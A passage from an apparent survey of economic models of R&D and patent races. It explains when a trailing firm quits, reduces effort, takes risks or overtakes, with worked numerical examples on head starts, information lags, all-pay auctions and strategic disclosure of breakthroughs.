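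The model also assumes that experience builds up steadily, so A keeps its one-week lead whatever B learns. If one good result could put B ahead, A could no longer be sure of reaching the point of no return first, and B might have a reason to start.

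## When can a follower overtake by a breakthrough?

A follower can overtake when research has stages and luck determines who completes a stage first. In Fudenberg and colleagues' second model, a firm must make a preliminary invention, such as the basic concept of a product, before it can start developing a patentable design. Firms still can't vary their pace, and everyone learns immediately when a firm completes the first stage.

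Experience raises a firm's hazard rate in the first stage but not in the second, where the rate is constant. A firm that has led for years can therefore suddenly fall a whole stage behind.

### How luck reverses the order

Suppose the first stage costs 30 a year. A firm can't succeed in its first six months, and after that its hazard rate is 0.5 a year. The second stage costs 20 a year and also has a hazard rate of 0.5. The patent is worth 140, and the firms don't discount the future.

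A firm alone in the second stage needs two years on average, so it expects to make 140 − 40 = 100. If two firms are in the second stage, the first to finish takes one year on average. Each has a 50% chance of getting the patent and spends 20 on average, so each expects to make 70 − 20 = 50.

Now suppose A starts a week before B, but B makes the preliminary invention first. A could keep trying to reach the second stage, where it would expect to make 50. With a hazard rate of 0.5, that chance is worth 25 a year, but the research costs 30, so A quits. B would quit for the same reason if A succeeded first.

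The first stage is therefore a race for a prize of 100. B expects to make 4.8 from entering, so A's one-week lead doesn't keep B out. B wins the first stage 49.5 percent of the time, and when that happens A drops out. No head start would keep B out while A was still in the first stage, because B would expect to make at least 2.3 even if A had been at work for years.

This race can support only one firm, because if both carried on until one won the patent, each would expect to lose 10. Both can still afford to start because one will leave after the first breakthrough, before the losses build up. But if the patent were worth only 120, the prize for the first stage would fall to 80, and two level firms would each expect to lose 5 competing for it. Even the smallest lead would then keep B out, as in a one-stage race.

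### Three outcomes for the follower

In this example, a firm always quits when its rival completes the first stage. If the hazard rate keeps rising, a firm may eventually be so close to completing the stage itself that it would rather stay. Fudenberg and colleagues define a threshold of first-stage experience above which this happens. Their Proposition 2 says that the race has one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the follower does one of three things, depending on the costs, the prize and the hazard rates:

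- It drops out at the start.
- It competes until the leader's experience reaches the threshold, then leaves even if neither firm has made the preliminary invention.
- It keeps going past that date, and quits only if the leader completes the first stage before the follower has reached the threshold itself.

The follower may leave when the leader reaches the threshold because a breakthrough would no longer drive the leader out. In the example with a patent worth 140, if a firm's first-stage hazard rate doubles to 1 per year after three years of work, the threshold is about 20 months. If B completes the first stage before A has worked that long, A quits and B's success is worth 100. Just after that date, A would stay, and the same success is worth only about 73. Its value falls to 67 by the end of A's third year, as A gets closer to a breakthrough. B still competes in this case, despite the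 smaller reward.

Fudenberg and colleagues compare this to a race for a patent that will lose value when a substitute product appears. A follower who enters such a race may plan from the start to quit on a set date.

But splitting research into stages doesn't guarantee competition. Fudenberg and colleagues note that if firms could speed up, the extra cost of competing for the first stage could make a slight initial lead decisive again.

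Luck in completing the stages matters too. Doraszelski and Liu, whose model appears below, both list *Preemption in R&D races* (Lippman and McCardle, 1988) among the models in which the slightest advantage makes a rival drop out. Doraszelski describes it as a race in which firms complete the stages with certainty. In a 1987 paper by Lippman and McCardle, completion is random, and the follower works less than the leader but doesn't immediately leave.

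### Working less instead of quitting

Later models let firms choose how hard to work at each point in the race. In many of them, a follower reduces its effort without quitting, which economists call the discouragement effect. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, proved that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows. Their proof covers a race in which only the gap matters and, under certain conditions, one in which each firm's distance from the finish matters.

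Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, studied a race with two equally difficult stages. A firm chooses its hazard rate *h* and pays *c*(*h*) a year, with each increase in *h* costing more than the last. Let *Π* be a firm's expected profit from a given point onward. The first subscript is the number of stages the firm has completed, and the second is the number its rival has completed. For a leader and a follower one stage apart,

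*Π*₁₀ = [*h*₁₀*V* + *h*₀₁*Π*₁₁ − *c*(*h*₁₀)] / (*r* + *h*₁₀ + *h*₀₁)

*Π*₀₁ = [*h*₀₁*Π*₁₁ − *c*(*h*₀₁)] / (*r* + *h*₁₀ + *h*₀₁)

The leader wins *V* if it succeeds next. If the follower succeeds next, the firms are level and each can expect *Π*₁₁. Each firm raises its effort until a little more would cost as much as it adds to expected profit:

*c*′(*h*₁₀) = *V* − *Π*₁₀ and *c*′(*h*₀₁) = *Π*₁₁ − *Π*₀₁

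where *c*′ is the cost of a small increase in the hazard rate. The right-hand sides are what each firm gains from its next success. When the firms are level with one stage left, the equations are

*Π*₁₁ = [*h*₁₁*V* − *c*(*h*₁₁)] / (*r* + 2*h*₁₁) and *c*′(*h*₁₁) = *V* − *Π*₁₁

and at the start they are

*Π*₀₀ = [*h*₀₀(*Π*₁₀ + *Π*₀₁) − *c*(*h*₀₀)] / (*r* + 2*h*₀₀) and *c*′(*h*₀₀) = *Π*₁₀ − *Π*₀₀

These can be solved backward from the last stage. Vickers worked out a case with no discounting and a cost of *h*²/2, so that *c*′(*h*) is simply *h*. With the firms level and one stage left, *Π*₁₁ = *V*/2 − *h*₁₁/4. Combining this with *h*₁₁ = *V* − *Π*₁₁ gives a hazard rate of 2*V*/3 and an expected profit of *V*/3. If the prize is 1 and time is in years, the full solution is:

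| Position | Hazard rate | Spending per year | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, two stages left | 0.359 | 0.064 | 0.26 |
| One stage ahead | 0.378 | 0.071 | 0.62 |
| One stage behind | 0.250 | 0.031 | 0.08 |
| Level, one stage left | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.33 |

When one firm makes the first breakthrough, the other reduces its hazard rate by 30 percent and its spending by half. The follower then has about a 20 percent chance of winning. If it matched the leader's effort, it would have a 25 percent chance, because it would have to win two even contests in a row. So in this case most of the follower's disadvantage comes from being a stage behind, and a little comes from its reduced effort.

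Discouragement matters more when the gap is wider. In Vickers's three-stage version, a follower with all three stages left, facing a leader with only one, has a hazard rate of 0.069 against the leader's 0.170. The follower wins about 6 percent of the time, but would win 12.5 percent of the time if the efforts were equal.

If the follower catches up, both firms greatly increase their spending. Rasmusen (1989), in the abandoned draft *A Theory of Rivalry*, uses this to explain why leaders try harder. Staying ahead spares the leader an intense contest, which the follower has to pay for if it catches up. In Vickers's example, catching up raises the follower's expected profit by 0.25 but lowers the leader's by 0.29.

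Grossman and Shapiro proved that in their two-stage race, the leader always works harder than a follower one stage behind, and that both speed up if the follower draws level. They found no such rule for what happens when one firm first takes the lead. In their simulations, the leader usually sped up and a follower that stayed in the race never did. But they constructed an example in which both firms speed up after the first breakthrough. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo 2002), a laboratory test, found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind.

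### When discouragement becomes exit

In Vickers's example, a very small effort costs almost nothing, so the follower never quits. Grossman and Shapiro add a fixed cost of staying active, such as the cost of keeping a laboratory open. The follower then quits if the expected profit from drawing level, *Π*₁₁, is less than the lowest average cost of achieving a success.

If we add a fixed cost of 0.05 a year to the example, or 5 percent of the prize, the follower quits. Catching up would be worth 0.287, but completing a stage costs at least 0.316 on average. Both firms still enter the race, each with a hazard rate of about 0.52. After the first breakthrough, the follower quits and the leader slows to a hazard rate of 0.32.

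In Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, the follower was also more likely to quit if the prize was small, the firms discounted the future heavily, or the cost of extra effort rose steeply.

The leader could instead license its breakthrough to the follower, which would put them level. In Vickers's example, this would lower their combined expected profit from 0.71 to 0.67 because they would compete harder. No licence fee could therefore make both better off. Grossman and Shapiro found that licensing can be profitable if the firms are in a hurry, because two laboratories are likely to finish sooner than one.

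### Races in which only the gap matters

In a tug-of-war, the winner is the first to get a certain number of stages ahead. Vickers solved this version exactly, using the same costs. If each firm's effort is 1 when they are level, it changes with the gap as follows:

| Gap in stages | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Chance that the leader completes the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
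| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 8/9 |

Once the follower falls back, the leader can also ease off. Vickers then considered dividing the same total lead needed to win into smaller and smaller stages. As the stages shrink, any given lead consists of more of them, and both firms' efforts at that lead fall toward zero. With very small stages, a modest lead has nearly the same effect as epsilon-preemption, even though neither firm formally leaves the race.

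The result depends on how much luck remains as the steps get smaller. *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost* (2025) analyzes a limit with very fine steps and a lot of randomness. Players still spend heavily in a "battlefield region", and their spending falls quickly on either side of it. But this balance is easily upset if one player's incentives change relative to the other's. Cao (2014), in *Racing under uncertainty*, found a similar discouragement effect in a continuous race with unequal players and more general costs.

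### Followers who work harder

In Doraszelski's model, the follower usually outspends the leader, which can spend less because of its past work. In a staged race, by contrast, unfinished work on the current stage is worth nothing, and a firm that completes a stage has more reason to hurry because the prize is closer.

In Doraszelski's model, a firm with enough experience may also spend more when its rival makes progress, because the race is then likely to end soon and the firm would not have to keep up the extra spending for long. A larger prize can have the same effect. In one of Doraszelski's examples, a firm cuts its effort when its rival makes progress, but works harder if the prize is a hundred times larger.

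Doraszelski used this example to criticize a 1985 version of Kenneth Judd's work, which solved a multistage race approximately by assuming the prize was close to zero. The published version, *Closed-loop equilibrium in a multi-stage innovation race* (Judd, 2003), also assumes a small prize and lets firms choose among several projects. It concludes that a firm's response to its rival's progress could be positive or negative.

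A race with no finish gives a follower another reason to keep trying. In Hörner's (2004) *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, two firms keep innovating, and a firm's position depends on how many more or fewer innovations it has made than its rival. A firm may invest when it is behind to regain the lead, and when it is well ahead to secure it. Competition is not always most intense when the firms are close.

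Rewards along the way can also keep a follower active. Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, studied a series of battles, each won by whoever spends more. Suppose the final prize is worth 100 to each of two players, and A needs one more win while B needs two. If B catches up, the last battle will be so expensive that B expects no profit from it. Without a reward for winning individual battles, B therefore gives up as soon as it is one win behind.

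If each battle also carries a prize of 10, B continues to compete. When B needs two wins, winning the next battle would draw it level with A, but it does so only about 5 percent of the time because A is also fighting for the final prize and B is fighting only for the 10. When B needs three wins, its chance in the next battle rises to 50 percent, because A would still be ahead after losing and so both are competing only for the 10.

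Winning a battle can also make later ones easier, for instance by giving a firm better equipment. In a model with this effect, Clark, Nilssen and Sand (*Keep On Fighting*, 2014) found that at some stage the player who is behind can be expected to put in more effort than the one ahead.

### Taking risks to catch up

A follower can also change how it works. Say B is two steps behind and A is moving at the same speed, so ordinary work will never close the gap. A long shot has a 10 percent chance of moving B three steps forward relative to A, and otherwise sets it back three. B loses 2.4 steps on average, but if the long shot succeeds, B leads by one step. If it fails, B can quit, so being further behind does it little harm.

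*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023) models a race in which each firm pays a running cost to stay in and chooses between steady progress and a risky method. In the basic model, only the firm currently ahead can win, and its chance of winning is constant over time. A follower always chooses the risky method, however poor the average return, until it falls so far behind that it quits.

The leader usually chooses steady work if the risky method has a lower average return. If the risky method's average return is slightly higher, the leader uses it only when the follower is close to giving up. At that point, a little more progress may drive the follower out, and the lead is large enough that a setback is unlikely to erase it.

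In Liu's model, the follower tolerates a larger gap when the prize is bigger or the running cost is lower. If the risky method becomes less variable, or its average return gets much worse, the gap the follower tolerates shrinks toward zero and the outcome approaches epsilon-preemption. Liu contrasts this model with a 2007 model by Anderson and Cabral, in which players choose how variable their progress is but can't change its average or leave the race.

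*Two Ways to the Top* describes a follower that takes risks only when it is far behind. Ordinary research gets more expensive for the follower as the gap grows, but a "crazy" method with a low chance of success always costs the same, so the follower switches to it once the gap is large enough. A single success then puts the follower in the lead. Judd found that, from society's point of view, competing innovators invest relatively too much in risky projects.

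### What makes followers quit, slow down or catch up

A follower is more likely to stay in the race if one success can change who is ahead, or if it can stay active at little cost. Neither condition makes it work harder than the leader. In models where it does, it has another reason to spend, such as past work that lets the leader ease off.

| Assumptions | What the follower does | Source |
|---|---|---|
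| Room for only one firm, visible progress, and no way to overtake | Quits at once | Fudenberg and colleagues |
| Two stages decided partly by luck, with a fixed pace | Quits at once if the prize is small; otherwise competes, but may quit if its rival completes the first stage | Fudenberg and colleagues |
| Two or more stages decided by luck, with small efforts almost free | Stays but works less than the leader | Vickers |
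| Two stages decided by luck, with a large enough fixed cost | Quits when it falls a stage behind | Grossman and Shapiro |
| Past work keeps adding to the chance of success | Usually works harder than the leader | Doraszelski |
| A separate prize for winning each stage | Keeps competing, even from far behind | Konrad and Kovenock |
| No finishing line | Invests to regain the lead | Hörner |
| A choice between steady and risky research | Takes risks, then quits if it falls too far behind | Liu |

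## What if firms learn of each other's progress late, or not before the end?

A follower can also overtake without luck if it catches up before the leader notices. In Harris and Vickers's multi-step race, the leader could finish at an easy pace because it would see the follower speed up in time to respond. Fudenberg and colleagues' third model removes that protection because each firm learns what its rival has done only after an information lag. Research is again certain to produce the invention, and firms can again choose their pace.

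### A race with delayed news

The race runs in periods. At the start of a period, each firm knows exactly how much research the other has done. Each firm then chooses its effort for that period without seeing the other's choice, so the information lag is the length of a period.

As in the race in steps, a firm can do nothing, go slowly and advance one step, or go fast and advance two steps at more than twice the cost. Fudenberg and colleagues also assume that half the prize is worth more than the cost of going fast for one period, so a firm would pay that cost if it guaranteed a tie. They also limit the length of the race, but only to shorten the analysis.

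The first firm to complete the required number of steps wins. If both finish in the same period, the one that has taken more steps wins, and if they are still tied, a coin toss decides. So a firm that needs only one more step may still go fast, because the extra step would break a tie.

In this example, the prize is 100, a period of slow work costs 4, and a period of fast work costs 12. Doing nothing is free, and discounting is small enough to ignore.

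### Close to the finish

Suppose A and B are both one step from the end. If both go slowly, each has an even chance of winning the prize and expects 50 − 4 = 46. If only one goes fast, it wins outright and makes 100 − 12 = 88, while the slow firm loses the race and the 4 it spent. Both therefore go fast, and each expects 50 − 12 = 38.

Now suppose A is one step from the end and B is two. B can't win or tie by going slowly, so it either quits or goes fast. The profits are:

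| | B quits | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A makes 96, B makes 0 | They tie: A expects 46, B expects 38 |
| **A goes fast** | A makes 88, B makes 0 | A makes 88, B loses 12 |

As in the earlier example of a leader and a follower, only a mixed strategy is stable. B is indifferent between sprinting and not sprinting when the expected gain from a tie equals the cost of a sprint. A tie is worth 50 to B and a sprint costs 12, so A must go slowly with probability 12/50 = 0.24.

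A makes 88 for certain by going fast. If B quits with probability *q*, A expects 96*q* + 46(1 − *q*) from going slowly. These payoffs are equal when *q* is 0.84, so B quits 84 percent of the time and sprints 16 percent of the time.

The 1983 paper's general formula for how often the follower quits doesn't cover this last step, because it assumes that a leader who goes fast now will have less to do later, and here the race is about to end. The formula would give 0.91 instead of 0.84.

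B's sprint succeeds only if A happens to be going slowly, so B draws level in about 4 percent of these races and wins about 2 percent. B's expected winnings and expected spending are both 1.92, so it gains nothing from the information lag. Because of the lag, A expects to make 88 instead of the 96 it would have made if it could have counted on B to quit.

B's expected profit from sprinting has to be zero. If it were positive, B would always sprint. A would expect this and always go fast, so the sprint would never work.

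### One step behind, or two

The same reasoning explains why a larger gap ends the race. Suppose B is two steps behind. At best, B goes fast while A goes slowly, which leaves B one step behind. But a follower one step behind expects to make nothing, so B would not recover the 12 it spent. B therefore quits at once, and A goes slowly for the rest of the race. The main part of Fudenberg and colleagues' Proposition 3 is that a follower drops out if it is two or more steps behind, however far the firms are from the finish.

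A follower that is one step behind may compete, but only in the later part of the race. Working backward from the last step gives these probabilities:

| Steps the leader has left | Leader goes slowly | Follower quits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 84% |
| 2 | 32% | 93% |
| 3 | 32% | 91% |
| 4 | 46% | 93% |
| 5 | 46% | 92% |
| 6 | 86% | 94% |
| 7 | 86% | 93% |
| 8 or more | 100% | 100% |

When the leader has eight steps left, B could still catch up unseen, but it would gain too little. The firms would be level with seven steps to go, and both would then go fast until the end. That takes four periods and costs each of them 48, so each would expect to make only 2, which is less than the 12 B would have to pay to catch up.

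Firms that are level with eight steps left also go fast throughout. Together they spend 96 and finish in four periods, whereas a lone firm would spend 32 and take eight periods.

If level firms each have nine steps left, going fast all the way would cost each firm 60, while half the prize is 50. In this example, each firm then goes fast 85 percent of the time, goes slowly 9 percent and does nothing 6 percent, and expects no profit. At some other prizes, such as 110, level firms this far from the finish can also settle on unequal plans that give one of them a profit. Once one firm gets ahead, the follower's position is still worth nothing.

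A bigger prize makes no difference to a follower two steps behind, but it lengthens the part of the race in which closer rivals compete. With a prize of 200, a follower one step behind may sprint when the leader has up to 15 steps left, instead of 7 with the smaller prize.

Fudenberg and colleagues write that a bigger prize also makes the follower work harder on average, and so makes leapfrogging more likely. In this example, that holds only at positions where the follower would have been certain to quit with the smaller prize. At the last step, doubling the prize halves the chance that B sprints, from 16 to 8 percent. A has more to lose from a tie when the prize is bigger, so it will go slowly only if B is less likely to sprint.

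### What happens as the lag shrinks

Suppose each period was a year, and the firms now learn of each other's progress every six months. In half a year, a firm can advance half a step for 2 or a full step for 6. This is the same race with steps half as large, so B now competes only if it is no more than half a step behind. If B is a full step behind, it quits at once, whereas it might have tried to catch up when the firms learned of each other's progress only once a year.

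Whether the follower competes depends on how much ground it can make up before the leader finds out. Here a fast firm moves twice as quickly as a slow one, so during one lag it can gain as much ground as a slow firm covers in that time. With a lag of a year, B may compete when it is a year of slow work behind, but with a lag of a week, it must be within a week of slow work.

Even within that range, B is less likely to try. If A is half a step from the end and B is a full step away, a sprint costs 6 and a tie is still worth 50. A goes slowly 12 percent of the time and B sprints 8 percent of the time, so B draws level in about 1 percent of races. Halving the lag cuts B's chance of catching up to a quarter of what it was.

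As the lag approaches zero, firms compete only if they are exactly level, and the outcome is epsilon-preemption. Fudenberg and colleagues take this as confirmation that the result doesn't depend on the fixed pace of research in their first model.

They were more cautious about the result that the follower earns zero profit. They expected their main results to survive some luck in discovery, but not every combination of luck and delay. With enough uncertainty and a long enough lag, a follower can expect to make a profit. In the deterministic race, one extra step can turn a certain loss into a certain win, so firms spend until the follower has nothing to gain. When luck matters a lot, extra effort only improves the odds, and a firm that is behind may have a fair chance of winning at a reasonable cost.

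Fudenberg and colleagues point to Lee and Wilde's memoryless model as the extreme case. Its firms choose their spending once and never respond to each other, as if the information lag were infinite, and more than one can make a profit. Fudenberg and colleagues argue that one could easily add experience and a head start to this model without changing this outcome. Whether a follower's position is worth anything should then depend on the amount of luck, the length of the lag and how the hazard rate responds to research.

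A lag can also help the firm in front. When progress stays hidden for a fixed time, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

### When firms see nothing until the end

The single-bid race is the opposite extreme from instant news. Each firm chooses its total spending once, in this case without seeing what its rival spends. Economists call it an all-pay auction because the losers pay too. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, list research races among its uses, along with lobbying, political campaigns and competition for promotion.

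Suppose both firms know that the prize is 100 and that A has a head start worth 10. A's past research counts as much as 10 of new spending, so B has to spend at least 10 more than A to have any chance of winning. Konrad (2002) solved this two-player case in *Investment in the Absence of Property Rights*, and Siegel (2011) extended it to more players and prizes in *Head Starts in Contests*.

Both firms still choose their spending at random when A has a head start, but A can now guarantee itself a profit of 10 by spending 90 to bring its total to 100. B will never spend more than the prize's value of 100, so A would be sure to win. In equilibrium, A expects the same profit from every total it might choose. To reach a total of *s*, A spends *s* − 10, so it expects a profit of 10 if that total wins with a probability of *s* percent, because 100 × *s*/100 − (*s* − 10) = 10.

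A's head start alone, a total of 10, must therefore win 10 percent of the time. B never spends a positive amount below 10, because it would be sure to lose, so it must stay out 10 percent of the time. Otherwise, it spends between 10 and 100, with all amounts equally likely.

B must break even at every amount it might spend. If it spends 60, for example, it must win 60 percent of the time. So A relies on its head start alone 10 percent of the time, and otherwise brings its total to between 10 and 100, again with all totals equally likely.

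A wins whenever B stays out, which happens 10 percent of the time. In another 81 percent of races, both firms spend something and are equally likely to win. In the remaining 9 percent, only B spends, and B wins. A's chance of winning is therefore 0.10 + 0.81/2, or 50.5 percent. A spends 40.5 on average, so its expected profit is 50.5 − 40.5, or 10. B wins 49.5 percent of the time and spends 49.5 on average, so it expects no profit.

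If the firms could watch each other throughout, as in the deterministic race with very short turns, the smallest lead would make B quit for certain. Here a head start worth a tenth of the prize raises A's chance of winning by only half a percentage point. If the head start is a fraction *a* of the prize, A wins with probability (1 + *a*²)/2, so small leads have almost no effect on who wins:

| A's head start | B stays out | A wins | A's expected profit | Combined spending |
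|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 1% | 50.005% | 1 | 99 |
| 10 | 10% | 50.5% | 10 | 90 |
| 50 | 50% | 62.5% | 50 | 50 |
| 100 or more | Always | 100% | 100 | 0 |

B is certain to stay out only if A's head start is worth at least as much as the prize. A smaller lead is worth no more to A than the research behind it. But when both firms can see each other's progress, any lead is worth the full profit A would make without a rival.

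### Which firm needs to see the other

The leader gains most when it can see the follower's spending. Suppose B, the follower, has to choose first and A sees its choice. A would spend up to 100, for a total of 110 with its head start, so B could win only by spending more than the prize is worth. B stays out, and A makes the full 100 on its head start alone.

If A chooses first and B sees its choice, A has to spend 90 to keep B out. That leaves A a profit of 10, the same as when neither firm can see the other. If B chooses first and A can respond, A's profit is ten times as large. B stays out for certain under either order. Segev and Sela analyze contests of this kind, in which each player sees what the earlier ones have done, in *Sequential All-Pay Auctions with Head Starts*.

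A leader that can't see its rival's progress has to spend on research as if the rival might be working at full speed, even though the rival may already have given up.

### Advantages other than a head start

A firm may also be stronger because the prize is worth more to it. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, found that in lobbying contests of this type, unequal values discourage those who value the prize less. They used this to explain why few groups compete for political favors, and why those groups spend little compared with what the favors are worth.

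Suppose the prize is worth 100 to A and 90 to B, and neither has a head start. In the equilibrium that Baye and colleagues credit to Hillman and Riley, B again stays out 10 percent of the time, A expects a profit of 10 and B expects to break even. But A now wins 55 percent of the time and spends 45 on average, while B spends 40.5. Baye and colleagues note that a difference in ability works the same way. If the prize is worth 100 to both firms but research costs B a ninth more than it costs A, B behaves as if the prize were worth 90.

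A stronger firm may spend more or less than its rival, depending on why it is stronger. Siegel found that firms with larger head starts spend less on average but win more often, while firms that value the prize more spend more and win more often. An outsider who saw only the two research budgets could not tell which firm was ahead.

### How a small lead can shut out a third firm

Even when firms can't see each other's progress, the second firm's slight lead over the third can keep the third out of the race. Suppose A is 10 ahead of B, and a third firm, C, is 1 behind B. In Siegel's equilibrium, A and B compete as before, and C stays out for certain. C would stay out however small its distance from B.

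B only just breaks even against A. C would have to spend slightly more than B to reach any given total, and it would have to beat B as well as A, so it would lose money at every level of spending. With one prize, an arbitrarily small disadvantage excludes the third firm, although it barely affects the second.

If the two weaker firms are exactly equal, both may compete. Baye and colleagues show that there are infinitely many equilibria in which they do. When the prize is worth 100 to A and 90 to each of its two rivals, every equilibrium has a 10 percent chance that both rivals stay out, and A's expected profit is 10. Adding a rival that is no stronger than the existing one does not reduce the leader's expected profit.

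### When the follower doesn't know how far behind it is

So far, B has known the exact size of A's head start. In *The Value of Information in Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions*, Seel (2013) assumes that only A knows it, while B knows how likely each size is.

Suppose the prize is 100 and A's head start could be anything from 0 to 99, with all sizes equally likely. B then spends as if A had no head start, choosing an amount between 0 and 100 at random and spending 50 on average. A wins only half the time, even though its head start averages 49.5. But if the head start could be anything from 0 to 101, B stays out for certain, and A wins without spending anything new.

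This sudden change depends on whether B could profit in its best case, in which A adds nothing to its head start. If B spends 50, it then wins whenever the head start is below 50. With head starts of up to 99, B would win slightly more than half the time and make a small profit. A has to spend a little to remove that profit, and B keeps competing. With head starts of up to 101, B would win slightly less than half the time and lose money even in its best case, so it has no reason to spend anything.

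If both firms knew the head start was 50, B would stay out half the time. When B has to guess, a change of 1 in the average head start can determine whether it competes. A follower's belief about the leader's progress can therefore matter more than the progress itself.

### When research results come late

In all these races, a firm at least knows how its own research is going. But an experiment can take years to produce a result. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, cite an estimate that a new drug takes a median of 7.3 years to go from first human trial to approval. They model a race in which firms see each other's spending immediately but learn the result of any experiment, including their own, only after a fixed delay.

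Investors arrive one after another, and each decides once how much to invest. Nobody knows whether the invention is possible. The first investor to succeed wins the whole prize and ends the race. An investor therefore risks paying for something impossible, or losing to someone who has already started an experiment.

Let *p* be the probability, given the failures so far, that the invention is possible. Let *K* be the total investment in experiments that are still running, and *λ* the rate at which investment produces successes if the invention is possible. The chance that the invention is possible and that no running experiment wins first is

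*μ* = *p* × e^(−*λK*)

Investors put in everything they have if *μ* is above a break-even level, and nothing if it is below.

In one of Klein and colleagues' examples, investing at the full rate costs 0.2 per unit of time, the prize is 1, *λ* is 0.7 and the break-even level is about 0.29. If the time unit is a year, results arrive after one year. Investors who start out thinking that the invention has a 40 percent chance of being possible then invest at the full rate for almost six months. By that point, so many experiments are running that *μ* has fallen to the break-even level, and they stop investing.

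Investors are waiting because someone else may already have won. They are no more pessimistic than at the start, because no results have come in yet. After a year, the first experiments begin to fail. Each failure makes the invention look less likely, but it also removes a competitor. Investment resumes at 40 percent of the full rate, falls to about 32 percent, and stops again after almost six months. This pattern repeats, with less investment each time, until a success ends the race.

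Without a lag, investors would invest at the full rate until they became too pessimistic, and then stop for good. A lag can be too short to cause breaks. In the same example, if investors start 90 percent confident, they invest at the full rate for about 3.7 years and then gradually cut back without stopping.

In the 1983 models, a follower drops out permanently because it knows the leader will stay ahead. In Klein and colleagues' model, by contrast, experiments under way may keep newcomers out only until the results arrive, and others can invest if the experiments fail.

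Klein and colleagues compare this outcome with the choices of a single funding agency that pays for all the research and collects the prize. If no success arrived, the agency would invest the same total as the competing investors, but would spread it differently over time. Competing investors put in too much early on, because each has only one opportunity and can't wait to see how earlier experiments turn out.

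The breaks in investment depend partly on what investors know and how their costs rise. If nobody knows exactly how long results will take, investment can still stop and restart, but only a limited number of times. If each extra unit of investment costs more than the last, a small investment is always worthwhile, so investors never stop completely, though total investment may still rise and fall. If investors can choose when to invest and the lag is long enough, they invest in bursts one lag apart and compete away all their expected profit.

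## What if progress is secret, and would a leader reveal its lead?

A firm may be unable to observe its rival's progress until the rival announces a finished product. The firm can still draw conclusions from how much time has passed, and a firm that has made progress can choose to prove it.

### Judging a rival by its silence

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) studies two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. The race works like Vickers's two-stage example, but each firm keeps its first breakthrough secret. All a firm knows about its rival is that the rival hasn't won yet.

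Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgment, that B has already had its first breakthrough. Let *e*₀ be a firm's hazard rate before its first breakthrough and *e*₁ its hazard rate afterward. Then *p* changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = (1 − *p*)(*e*₀ − *p e*₁)

At the start, *p* is zero. It rises as B has more time to make a breakthrough. But if B had made one long ago, it would probably have won by now, so a continuing race is evidence against an early breakthrough. The two effects balance when *p* reaches *e*₀/*e*₁, which is below 1 because firms work harder after the first breakthrough.

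In Vickers's example, where the prize is 1 and firms don't discount the future, Kocourek's equations give a ceiling of about 58 percent. A thinks there is a 24 percent chance that B has had its first breakthrough after one year, 37 percent after two years and 50 percent after four and a half. Each firm's effort and expected profit change as follows:

| | At the start | After a long time with no winner |
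|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate before the first breakthrough | 0.345 | 0.309 |
| Hazard rate after the first breakthrough | 0.393 | 0.536 |
| Expected profit before the first breakthrough | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Expected profit after the first breakthrough | 0.61 | 0.46 |

As in the public race, a firm's effort depends on how much its next breakthrough would add to its expected profit. That expected profit falls as the rival becomes more likely to be close to finishing. With one stage left, the firm speeds up, because the prize stays the same and winning it would therefore add more. With two stages left, it slows down, because the profit it could expect after a breakthrough falls by more than its current expected profit, so the breakthrough would add less.

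When breakthroughs are public, a firm cuts its effort by 30 percent as soon as its rival gets ahead. When they are secret, it cuts its effort by about 10 percent over several years, whether or not the rival has made any progress.

### When a leader would announce its breakthrough

Kocourek then lets firms prove they have had a breakthrough, at no cost and without revealing how they did it. A drug company might publish audited trial results but leave out the details of the drug. A phone maker might release a video of a working prototype.

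Suppose A proves that it has had its first breakthrough. If B hasn't had one, B works less. But if B has had one, or catches up later, it knows that the firms are level and works harder than it otherwise would. B will never reveal its own breakthrough afterward, so B knows where both firms stand and A doesn't. When both firms have one stage left and only A's progress is public, A is too optimistic about its chances, and B works harder and is better off.

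Whether to reveal therefore depends on how long B is likely to stay behind. Kocourek measures the difficulty of research by *αr*/*V*, where *α* sets the cost of effort, *r* is the discount rate and *V* is the prize. In Vickers's example, *α* and *V* are both 1, so difficulty is equal to the discount rate:

| Difficulty | What a firm does after its first breakthrough, if its rival has revealed nothing |
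|---|---|
| Below about 0.111 | Never reveals it |
| 0.111 to 0.171 | May reveal it, up to a deadline |
| Above about 0.171 | Reveals it at once |

Another way to judge difficulty is by what a firm could expect to earn without a rival. If that is more than 34.8 percent of the prize, research is easy enough that firms keep quiet, and if it is less than 26.3 percent, they reveal at once. Between those values, each firm would like the other to reveal first. They use a mixed strategy until the deadline, after which the rival is too likely to have had its own breakthrough.

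A firm with cheaper research has more reason to reveal a breakthrough, because its rival will probably take longer to catch up. In one of Kocourek's examples, research costs one firm half as much as it costs the other. The low-cost firm reveals any breakthrough it makes before a deadline, and the high-cost firm never reveals its own.

Kocourek found these thresholds numerically. Across the range he plots, revealing progress changes a firm's expected profit by at most about 1.5 percent of the prize. As in Vickers's example, the follower never quits.

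Kocourek and Kováč have since written a 2026 version under the same title. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, says it explains when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing its research. Ding also describes a 2026 paper by Shao, Wu and Zhang, in which reaching a milestone encourages the rival by showing that the technology is feasible, but discourages it by showing that the firm has a wider lead. Firms disclose when the discouragement is stronger.

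### When proof helps the rival

A leader that proves its lead often gives away some know-how. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models a leader that has finished the first stage of its research and must decide whether to pay for the second. Publishing its results costs a little and may help the follower. A leader that planned to abandon the project would have no reason to publish, so publication shows that it means to continue.

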